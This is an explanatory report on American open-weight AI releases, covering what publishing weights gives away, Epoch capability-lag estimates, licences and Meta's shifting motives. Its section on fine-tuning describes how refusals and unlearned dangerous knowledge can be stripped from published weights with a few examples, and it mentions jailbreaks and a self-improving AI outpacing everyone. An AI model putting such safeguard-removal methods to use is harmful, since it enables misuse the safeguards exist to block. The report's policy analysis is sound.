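# Open-weight AI releases by American developers and the national-security objections to them

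## What does a developer give away when it publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Several American companies, above all Meta and OpenAI, have published such models, and people in rival states can download them as easily as anyone else. Critics object that the companies are handing over a strategic asset or a dangerous tool. Successive US administrations have nevertheless declined since 2024 to restrict the releases, and since 2025 the government has promoted them. The strength of the objections depends partly on what exactly a developer gives away with the weights.

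A language model works by arithmetic. Software cuts the user's text into short pieces (tokens), turns each piece into a list of numbers and passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, until a probability for each possible next token comes out. The weights are the numbers by which the model multiplies. Nobody writes them by hand. The developer starts from more or less arbitrary values and runs a training program that adjusts them, example after example, until the model's outputs come close to the desired ones. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, described them in a July 2024 report as encoding what the model has learned. ("Parameters" strictly means the weights plus some other learned values, but most people use the two words interchangeably.)

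To run a model, a user needs its weights, its architecture (the plan for which numbers to multiply together), and a program that carries out the calculation. Developers of open-weight models publish the architecture along with the weights, so the download is enough to run the model on suitable machines.

A closed model's weights stay on computers that the developer owns or licenses. Customers use the model through a website or an app, or connect their own software through an API (application programming interface), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, ranks forms of access from models that no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to the unrestricted release of weights, data and code. In one intermediate arrangement, Anthropic,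 which makes the Claude models, lets vetted organisations use its cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws without giving them the weights, The Next Web reported in July 2026.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can watch for abuse, refuse requests, close accounts and fix a flaw for every user at once. It loses these abilities when it publishes the weights. In GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), Chinmayi Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, said that outsiders then hold the model and can keep using an old version after the developer has found a serious flaw in it.

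Developers also have incomplete control over models they offer only as a service. Users bypass the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaks), and the NTIA noted that some have weakened those safeguards through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. A developer sees little of what happens beyond its own interface, for instance when a customer builds a chatbot on the API and offers it to the public.

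### What the holder can do

The simplest use of a set of weights is to run the model privately. A hospital or a bank can process patient records or accounts without sending them to the developer. Everyone else who runs the model has the same privacy, and the developer cannot tell one user from another. Small models run on ordinary equipment. Muse Glimmer, which Meta published in August 2026, works without an internet connection on a single high-end graphics card, according to Notebookcheck.

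The holder can also change the model's behaviour or skills by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. The holder supplies new examples, such as legal contracts paired with good summaries, and a training program makes small adjustments to the weights to fit them. Because the model can already use language, this takes far less money, knowledge and computing power than training from scratch. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The NTIA expected the cost gap between fine-tuning and training from scratch to keep widening. Its example of a good use was adapting a model to a language missing from the original training text.

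Fine-tuning also removes refusals. A model declines to help with, say, a cyberattack largely because its developer trained it on examples of declining. This behaviour is encoded in the weights, so anyone who can edit them can train it away. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have also been undone, with researchers restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. One of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights, so these admissions run against its interest.

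Fine-tuning the largest models takes a good deal of computing power and skill, which for a time limits the work to well-resourced groups. This is a weak barrier, because one such group can remove a model's safeguards and pass the result to people who could not have done it themselves. A developer that filters hazardous material out of the training data leaves much less for an attacker to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that such filtering resists harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may reduce some useful abilities. It does not stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

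Finally, the holder can build products, within the terms of a licence. Muse Glimmer's licence allows modification and commercial use. The terms are tighter for Muse Spark Open, a much larger model that Meta released on 15 October 2026. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it sells access to the model. A licence restrains companies that fear a lawsuit, but it is much less likely to restrain a criminal group or a foreign army. The NTIA observed that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce even in ordinary cases.

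### The machine is not included

A publisher of weights does not supply the computing power to run them, and for a large model that is a real cost. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported. Engineers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, but they can round it to 8 bits, or one byte, usually with a modest loss of quality. Red Hat AI's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-FP8-block*, a compressed edition of the smaller Meta model, needs about half the disk space and memory of the original for this reason. At one byte each, the sum for the larger model is short:

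816 billion parameters × 1 byte = 816 billion bytes, or 816 gigabytes.

The weights take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each, 1,632 at two bytes and 408 at half a byte. A graphics card of the kind that runs Muse Glimmer has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the one-byte version would fill 34 of them, with no room left for the text the model is working on. Copying the file is easier than running the model, since 816 gigabytes take a little under two hours over a one-gigabit connection.

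Muse Spark Open uses only some of its parameters at a time. The Arabic news site Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) explains that the model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each specialised layer contains 256 blocks of weights ("experts") and selects 8 of them for each token. Only 42 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the total, take part in each step. This greatly reduces the computation but doesn't reduce the storage, because the next token may use different experts and all of them must be available.

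The model is easier to run than its 816-gigabyte size might suggest. Meta worked with Apple to get it running on two linked Mac Studio desktop computers. People who do not want to buy machines can rent them or pay a hosting company such as Groq or Together AI, both of which offer the model, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. Serving thousands of people at once requires a data centre and staff who know how to run it. The need for hardware is therefore a much greater obstacle for hobbyists than for companies or governments.

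### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer that regrets a release can delete the file from its own site and ask hosting platforms to do the same. But it cannot delete the copies people have already made, and anyone with a copy can share it. Mistral AI, a French company, released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to switch off. A developer can also publish a corrected version to fix a security flaw, but nobody has to install it.

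Takedowns still have some effect. Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from GitHub and Hugging Face, two widely used hosting sites, significantly hinders casual wrongdoers. Size also matters, as the NTIA pointed out, because large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands. Neither takedowns nor legal demands would hinder a state that has its own data centres and a copy of the weights.

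A developer can therefore publish a closed model's weights later, but it can never withdraw weights it has already published. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through a service, and released the weights last. Waiting leaves outside researchers and businesses without the model in the meantime, and for a model too weak to be dangerous, that loss may well exceed any gain in safety. Being able to change the decision is worth much more when a model could cause serious harm.

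Weights that a developer keeps closed can still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues describe them as attractive targets for thieves, including nation-states, and doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. As of December 2025, however, they had found no confirmed public case of weight theft.

### What the developer keeps

Publishing one model's weights does not oblige a developer to publish the next model's. Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models, for example, remain available only through the company's services. The developer usually keeps the training data and training code private. It also keeps its staff's knowledge of how to clean the data, which experiments failed, and how to keep a training run going across thousands of chips. Someone with the weights alone can adapt the finished model but cannot repeat the process that made it.

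Most specialists distinguish open-weight models from open-source ones. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone can read, change and share a program's source code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has also written one for AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the code used to prepare the data and train the system, the resulting parameters, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. Meta's Llama models don't meet this definition because Meta published neither the training code nor the data and restricted how the models can be used.

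Some critics want a stricter definition of open-source AI. The security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that training data are the true source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold some of them makes no sense (Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*). The Initiative answers that a stricter rule would shut open-source AI out of fields where the law forbids sharing the data. A rival that downloads an American open-weight model gets a finished product but rather little of what it needs to build the next one, and this matters more to the security argument than whether the model is called open source.

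Distillation narrows that gap. A developer asks a strong "teacher" model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains a "student" model to give similar ones. The student has its own weights, which may be far fewer. Meta made Muse Glimmer, with roughly 30 billion parameters, by distilling the larger Muse Spark. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, and that it can bring a follower to within a few months of the leader but not past it. He has an interest in the matter, since his company sells access to models that others might copy this way.

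Distillation needs only a model's answers, so it works on closed models too. But a company that runs a closed model as a service can limit the number of questions, look for suspicious patterns and shut accounts. Someone who holds the weights can ask as many questions as their hardware allows, and nobody else will know.

### Two views of what the weights are worth

Whether giving any of this away is a strategic loss depends on one's view of advanced AI. Those who see it as a superweapon believe it gives its holder a decisive advantage that must be kept from rivals. Amodei comes close to this view when he warns that an authoritarian government might build stronger models than America's and use them to gain "permanent military superiority". But he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he does not conclude that governments should ban open weights. He also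 points out that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and never publishes.

On the general-purpose-technology view, AI resembles electricity in that its benefits come from wide use, and spreading it adds to national strength. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and many other companies signed, comes close to stating this view. The signatories want the world to judge American leadership by whether the country builds "a strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector", not by any single frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). Several of them sell the chips and cloud services that such an ecosystem would use.

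A company that held the superweapon view would keep its best weights secret, spend heavily to guard them against spies, and give access only to selected customers or to none, even when publishing would earn more. It could still release older or weaker models if rivals already had something as good. A government with the same view would treat frontier weights much as it treats weapons designs. It would ban publication or require a licence for it, help companies prevent theft, and try to stop foreign developers from distilling American models, accepting the commercial damage to keep the lead.

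Someone who views AI as a general-purpose technology would expect a state to encourage publication, pay for computing power that small firms and universities could share, and worry mainly that foreign businesses might build on another country's models instead of its own. The state might still restrict a model with a specific dangerous ability, as governments restrict particular chemicals without restricting chemistry.

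A company that treats its weights as a commercial asset would publish them when wide use of its model helped it sell something else or catch up with a competitor, and would keep its best weights closed when it sold access to them. Closed weights are therefore consistent with either a profit motive or a belief that the weights are a superweapon. A change in the company's commercial position would help distinguish the two, because only a company withholding its weights for profit should then publish them.

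## What have American developers published, and how far behind the best models was it?

Publishing a model gives people less new capability if they could already pay to use a better one. How much a release adds therefore depends partly on how far the model trailed the best closed models at release. Among American open-weight models whose lag can be estimated in months, the lag has ranged from about one month to about eight.

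Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares models from different years by combining their results on many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. An open model's lag can be measured in points, or by how many months earlier a closed model with at least the same score came out. Both measures are rough because each score has a margin of error of several points.

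| Model | Released | Parameters | Licence | Best closed model then | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (Meta) | February 2023 | up to 65 billion | research only | GPT-4, 18 days later | 17 points |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | up to 70 billion | Llama licence | GPT-4 | 13 points |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | up to 405 billion | Llama licence | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 point, 1 month |
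| Gemma 3 (Google) | March 2025 | up to 27 billion | Google's own terms | o1 | 12 points, 6 months |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 400 billion, 17 billion active | Llama licence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 points, 7 months |
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 120 and 20 billion | Apache 2.0 | Grok 4 | 7 points, 8 months (larger model) |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 (Nvidia) | August 2025 | 9 billion | Nvidia's own licence | GPT-5 | – |
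| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | Claude Fable 5 (as of June) | – |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | 816 billion, 42 billion active | Muse Model License | Muse Wonder and its rivals at OpenAI and Anthropic | about 4 months, estimated |

Epoch's table has no scores for the GPT-3.5 models of 2022, so Llama 1 and Llama 2 have a gap in points only.

### The releases one by one

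Meta announced Llama 1 on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights, for non-commercial use, only to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry who applied. A week later someone put the weights on BitTorrent, and the link spread from the message board 4chan. Hugging Face took down copies at Meta's request, and GitHub later removed a script that downloaded the files, but copies kept circulating. Llama 1 was well behind the best models of the time. Llama 2, which Meta released openly that July and allowed businesses to use, was still 13 points behind GPT-4.

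Llama 3.1 came much closer to the best models. Epoch estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the 405-billion-parameter version, about 70 times as many as for the largest Llama 1 and more than its estimate for GPT-4. The model scored one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Of Meta's releases, this one gives the most support to critics who object that the company was publishing a frontier model.

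Meta fell further behind with Llama 4. It trained Maverick, the larger of the two versions it published in April 2025, with about a seventeenth of the computation it used for Llama 3.1. Epoch gives Maverick the same score as DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had published more than three months earlier, and nearly seven points less than DeepSeek's next model, R1. Meta also announced a third version, Behemoth, with about two trillion parameters, and claimed that it beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests, but never released it.

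OpenAI's gpt-oss models were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. They handle only text, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes them as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The testing company Artificial Analysis called the larger one the most intelligent American open-weight model, ahead of OpenAI's closed o3-mini but behind its o4-mini and o3 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also trailed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, though it was much smaller than either and could run on a single data-centre graphics card. Two days after gpt-oss came out, OpenAI released GPT-5 as a closed model, which widened the gap with the best model from 7 points to 9.

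Muse Glimmer was a small model meant for people's own machines, so the fairest comparison is with other small models. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) compares it with Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 on 22 tests. Glimmer comes first on 12 of them, Qwen on 8 and Gemma on 2. Hugging Face reprinted published scores and did not run the tests itself. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to fit on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

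With Muse Spark Open, Meta published a model it had already been selling. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta engineers, describes it as the closed model from August with additional training to make it harder to misuse. Muse Spark Open also shares a base model (the version before the final rounds of training) with the closed Muse Spark 1.3, so someone who downloads it gets much of the foundation of a newer product, but not that product's later training.

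The table's four-month figure is an inference. The first Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155 on Epoch's index, a level closed models had first reached two months earlier. Meta published the August version's weights a little over two months after releasing that version. If the August version was also two months behind the best models at its release, its weights came out about four months behind. That assumption may well be wrong by a month or two.

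Other American developers that publish weights include Microsoft, Databricks and Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, far below the best models.

### How Epoch measures the lag

Epoch estimated that the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the best model overall between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the last day on which the highest-scoring model overall at that time was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that day.

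Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The highest score by a closed model was about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. On the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 had caught up with the best closed models of five months earlier, just before Gemini 3 Pro.

The scores are uncertain, however, so Epoch recalculated them many times on randomly resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older record-holder if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule favors open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

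Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 gap is 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Open models may have fallen slightly further behind, but the change from three months to four is smaller than the effect of the choice of rule.

Epoch names two reasons why its figures may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Leading closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, so Epoch cannot score them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret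 often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve degraded versions.

The lag also depends on whether it is measured against the current best model or by how long open models took to match an older one. Llama 3.1 was one month behind the frontier in July 2024, but it was also the first open-weight model to clearly beat GPT-4 on Epoch's index, 16 months after GPT-4 appeared. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* likewise found that matching GPT-4 took more than a year. Both figures are right because closed models had improved by only four points in those 16 months. OpenAI's o1-preview then jumped six points ahead in September 2024, and an open model, DeepSeek-R1, passed it four months later. The lag can therefore shrink or grow as the leading models improve more slowly or quickly, even if open developers' pace doesn't change.

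An average over all abilities can also hide the lag in those that matter most for security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, estimated in October 2026 that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The lag was about seven months on a test of following furniture-assembly instructions.

Epoch's four-month average is the lag of the best open-weight model from any country, and every new leader in its table since January 2025 has been Chinese. On 28 May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was 8 points behind the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, while gpt-oss-120b was almost 19 points behind. Closed models had first reached gpt-oss-120b's score in December 2024, 17 months earlier. If only American developers had published weights, the gap that spring would have been much wider than Epoch's average.

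### Muse Spark Open against its rivals

Muse Spark Open narrowed the gap between American and Chinese open models but probably did not close it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims only that it is the most capable American open-weight model. AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that Meta also said the model rivals leading Chinese open models and in some cases outperforms them, a claim based on Meta's own evaluations.

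Meta's launch of Llama 4 is a particular reason to want independent tests of its models. Meta advertised a high score on LMArena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. LMArena responded that Meta had misread its policy and that the site would change its rules.

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines the results in an Intelligence Index. Version 4.3.2 combines ten evaluations, including coding tasks, long documents and very hard academic questions. The company replaces tests as models master them, so scores from different versions can't be compared. The April 2026 version of Muse Spark scored 52 at launch, but Artificial Analysis later estimated its score at 31 for the same, unchanged model.

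Comparisons within one version are safer. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that the first Muse Spark, a closed model, scored 52 at launch, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and ahead of China's open-weight GLM-5.1. Meta's best open model at the time, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 18, and the smaller Llama 4 Scout scored 13.

In June, the leading Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on version 4.1, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5, the best closed model, according to yaroslavvb (2026) in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. GLM-5.2 matched the score of GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. yaroslavvb's method is simpler than Epoch's and makes no allowance for uncertainty. It finds the earliest date on which any closed model reached the open model's score and counts the time since.

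In August Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the closed Muse Spark 1.2 a score of 57 at its extra-high reasoning setting. Muse Spark Open is a retrained copy of that model, so it should have scored close to that on the same version of the test, unless the extra safety training reduced its ability. On 23 October, eight days after Meta published the weights, Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot AI's new Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth among all models and expected it to lead the open-weight models. This implies that the three models above it were closed and that a Chinese open model had taken the lead from Meta's.

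Muse Spark Open was weaker than both the world's best models and Meta's own closed Wonder models. Meta had announced the Wonder models three days before it published Muse Spark Open, and claimed that they rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

### What the licences allow

The Llama 1 licence allowed only research use. From Llama 2 onwards, Meta let businesses use the models, subject to an acceptable use policy, but a firm with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a special licence, which Meta can refuse. Today Headline's *Meta releases Llama 4, a new crop of flagship AI models* reported that the Llama 4 licence also excludes people and companies based in the European Union, probably because of EU rules on AI and privacy.

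Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with none of these conditions. It lets anyone use, change and sell the model anywhere, and it doesn't list forbidden purposes. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, adding a separate usage policy, and Meta used it for Muse Glimmer. Artificial Analysis noted in August that all of Meta's earlier open releases had come under a Llama licence. Under Apache 2.0, Glimmer received the same openness rating from Artificial Analysis as several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2.

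Meta went back to its own terms for the larger model, Muse Spark Open. It says the Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The $20 million revenue threshold for selling access to the model applies to far more companies than the old threshold of 700 million users, which only a handful of companies reach, because many medium-sized software firms earn $20 million a year. The clause protects Meta's income from the model and affects hosting companies most.

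Neither the Llama licences nor Apache 2.0 excludes users for living in a rival state. Llama 4's geographical exclusion covers the EU, most of whose members are American allies, while a company in China could accept the same licence. Meta's Muse licence distinguishes between users by revenue, not nationality. The Llama terms require users to comply with trade laws, and the acceptable use policy forbids military use and espionage, so any foreign army that adapted a Llama model would breach the licence.

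## Why did Meta publish Llama, close its next model and then publish weights again?

Meta published a model close to the frontier in July 2024, kept its newest model closed in April 2026 and went back to publishing weights that August. Three motives could explain this. Meta may have judged some models too dangerous to publish. It may have been competing, first by giving away what its rivals sold and later by selling models itself. Or it may have published because it trailed the leading laboratories and had little to lose, in which case it should have stopped once it caught up. Competition fits the record best, particularly because Meta came to have its own model business to protect. Safety may well have mattered too, but Meta has published too little for outsiders to judge how much.

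### The 2024 letter

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, compared AI with operating systems in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published alongside Llama 3.1. Large technology companies once developed their own closed versions of Unix, but Linux, which anyone could use and change, eventually became the standard on servers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* quotes him saying he expected AI to develop in a similar way. Developers who adapt an open model or write tools for it make it more useful to others, while a closed model depends mostly on its owner for improvements.

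Zuckerberg also claimed that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 model on their own machines for roughly half the cost of using GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship. He expected Meta to save money too, as it had after publishing its server and data centre designs through the Open Compute Project, when manufacturers adopted the designs and Meta's own equipment became cheaper.

Zuckerberg said openly that he did not want Meta to depend on rivals. According to TIME, he traced his commitment to open source to a long struggle with Apple, whose iPhone software limits what Meta can build and whose App Store takes a share of Meta's revenue. If the best AI came only from a few closed suppliers, Meta could be in the same position again.

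Zuckerberg argued that closing models would deny them to American start-ups, universities and small businesses without keeping them from China, which he thought could steal them. He added that limiting American developers to closed models would make the United States less likely to lead in AI.

He also thought open models were safer, because outsiders could find and fix their flaws, and governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to stop criminals who had the same models. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, replied in TIME that some of those governments are authoritarian and would probably adapt models like Llama to hold on to power. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, saw the letter as part of a wider refusal by technology executives to take responsibility for the damage their products may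 cause.

TIME called the letter a deft political move. Legislators in California and Washington were then considering bills that would have limited what Meta could publish. Zuckerberg suggested that closed developers warned about open models partly because they made money by selling access to their own.

### What publishing costs a company that sells advertising

Meta's income comes overwhelmingly from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* (2026). In 2024 Meta needed language models for its apps, just as it needed servers, so it gained if models became cheap and lost if a few suppliers could charge what they liked.

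If a model about as good as OpenAI's can be downloaded free, a software firm that pays OpenAI per request can run that model itself or choose among competing hosting companies, and OpenAI has to lower its price or lose the customer. Meta loses no sales because it wasn't selling access to its models. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to fund research, whereas an open release would do so for closed providers. TIME reported that year that Meta's strategy had put its competitors under financial pressure.

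Meta also needed other companies to host its models because, as Columbia Journalism Review pointed out, it did not rent out computing power, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Open weights let it form partnerships with Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which could earn money by running Llama for customers.

Publishing weights has drawbacks, even for Meta. Nick Patience, an analyst at the advisory firm Futurum, points out that when a model runs on someone else's computer, its developer gets no record of what people ask or where the model fails (Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*). Meta values these records enough to offer developers a steep discount on its API if they let it train on their prompts and the model's answers. A rival can also train its own model on a published model's outputs.

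Meta's commercial interest explains the release of Llama 3.1 better than its position in the race does. The model came within a point of the best closed model on Epoch's index. If Meta had been publishing only because it was behind, it would have had reason to reconsider in July 2024, but Zuckerberg committed himself further to publishing. The release is weak evidence about whether safety was a motive, because his stated view of safety and Meta's commercial interest both favoured publication.

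### From "careful" to closed

Zuckerberg was more guarded in his next statement, on 30 July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every area, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He still wanted to share its benefits as widely as possible. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, noted that Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast a year earlier that a significant change in AI's abilities might make it unsafe to publish a model.

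Meta had no such model in July 2025. Its best published model, Llama 4 Maverick, was far behind the leaders and behind Chinese models that anyone could already download, so publishing another like it would have added little danger. The warning concerned future models, and it gave Meta a reason to close one later. The company was rebuilding its AI work at the time. Llama 4 had disappointed users, and Meta had just hired Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

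The group abandoned Behemoth, the unreleased third version of Llama 4. Sing Tao Headline's *Meta新AI模型传「闭源」 朱克伯格亲自指挥 训练工具包括通义千问* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, said that Zuckerberg was dissatisfied with the model and chose a new direction. This looks like a decision about quality, since a weak model is poor advertising whether its weights are open or closed, and nothing in the account suggests that Behemoth was dangerous.

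The same report described a successor code-named Avocado, due in spring 2026 and possibly closed. Zuckerberg was steering the company towards models it could make money from, and Wang favoured closed models. Managers had told some employees to stop discussing open source and Llama in public while Meta reconsidered whether the investment still made sense. Before Yann LeCun, the long-serving head of Meta's research laboratory and a firm supporter of open source, left the company, some employees were also encouraged to feature him less at talks and other public events.

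Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, which fits the date given for Avocado, and kept its weights private. The same day, Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). So Meta did not present the closure as a permanent change of policy.

Wang later gave a safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. He told Bloomberg Tech that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology, that other risks were also elevated, and that rival laboratories were having the same problem as their models grew. Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, which carried the remarks, reports that internal tests had found risks Meta could not safely contain in an open release.

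Meta's own safety assessment is consistent with this. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, concludes that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level "for release in Meta AI", the company's assistant. Some such safeguards, like screening requests about pathogens before they reach the model, are part of the service and would not protect a downloaded copy. A model that is safe enough to offer as a service can therefore still be too dangerous to publish.

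The timing weakens the safety explanation but does not refute it. If the Bloomberg report is right, Meta was considering a closed model for commercial reasons at least four months before the launch, and the executive who later cited biological risk already preferred closed models. Wang said that the warning signs appeared early in training, so Meta may already have known about them in December. The tests may also have supported a decision the company wanted to make anyway.

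The evidence that Meta closed its model for commercial reasons is more direct. On 9 July Meta began selling outside developers access to Muse Spark 1.1 through its own API, though Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Meta claims in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark as tech giant accelerates AI push* (Weiss, 2026) that the update surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta also closed its new image and video generators that month, which the Hindustan Times interpreted as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI and Google in *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI*. Wang's explanation does not cover these models, because an image generator does not teach anyone to make a pathogen, though they carry other risks, such as convincing fake photographs.

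### The August 2026 essay

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day and promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched with closed weights five days earlier.

Meta probably planned to sell Muse Spark 1.2 first and publish it later. Zuckerberg had promised open Muse models in April, and he had set out the themes of the essay in a newspaper article on 28 July, a week before the closed launch (Zuckerberg (2026), in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*). Meta could also hardly have trained, tested and documented a new model like Muse Glimmer in five days. Patience instead thinks that Meta reversed its decision within a working week, and that a change so fast must have been a response to something.

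Zuckerberg's main argument in the essay is that safety depends on preventing any person, company, government or AI from holding far more capable AI than everyone else. People hold different values, he writes, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them, and democracies deal with such disagreement by letting competing interests check each other. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they could use it to find and repair the weaknesses. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing.

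PPC Land pointed out that each of these examples compares AI that one party holds with AI that everyone holds equally, and leaves out the more likely case in which everyone has some access but a few have much more. Two people can run the same weights and get very different results if one has a laptop and the other a data centre. Zuckerberg's own answer to crime depends on that inequality, because he says the police and the military will have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models.

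He finds the inequality harder to accept in another passage, about an AI system that improves itself. He writes that such a system, running on a fraction of the world's computers, might gain more effective intelligence than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and other large companies build enough computing power to keep up, and use most of it for people's own goals. This relies on a few very large firms behaving well. Publishing weights would do little to help, because an individual who downloads a model has far too little computing power to keep pace with a self-improving system.

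The argument also doesn't require open weights. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous course is for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A company can avoid that by offering its best model to everyone through an app, without publishing its weights, and most of the access he promises is of this kind, with free versions for billions of people. Open weights add protection against the company changing its prices, withdrawing a model or refusing certain customers. The essay supports open source as a way to prevent concentration, but commits Meta only to releasing "some" models "soon".

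### What Zuckerberg asked of Washington

Zuckerberg also argues that America should distribute its models as widely as possible because the most widely used AI systems will spread the values of the countries that make them. He thinks even a two-month lead over other countries is extremely valuable, and that a rule delaying American releases by one month could endanger it.

He supports export controls on advanced chips, which he says have slowed foreign laboratories, but he also argues for publishing models that those laboratories can download. The two positions are compatible if computing power is the scarcer resource, because a laboratory that cannot buy enough chips can train fewer models and serve fewer customers, whatever weights it downloads.

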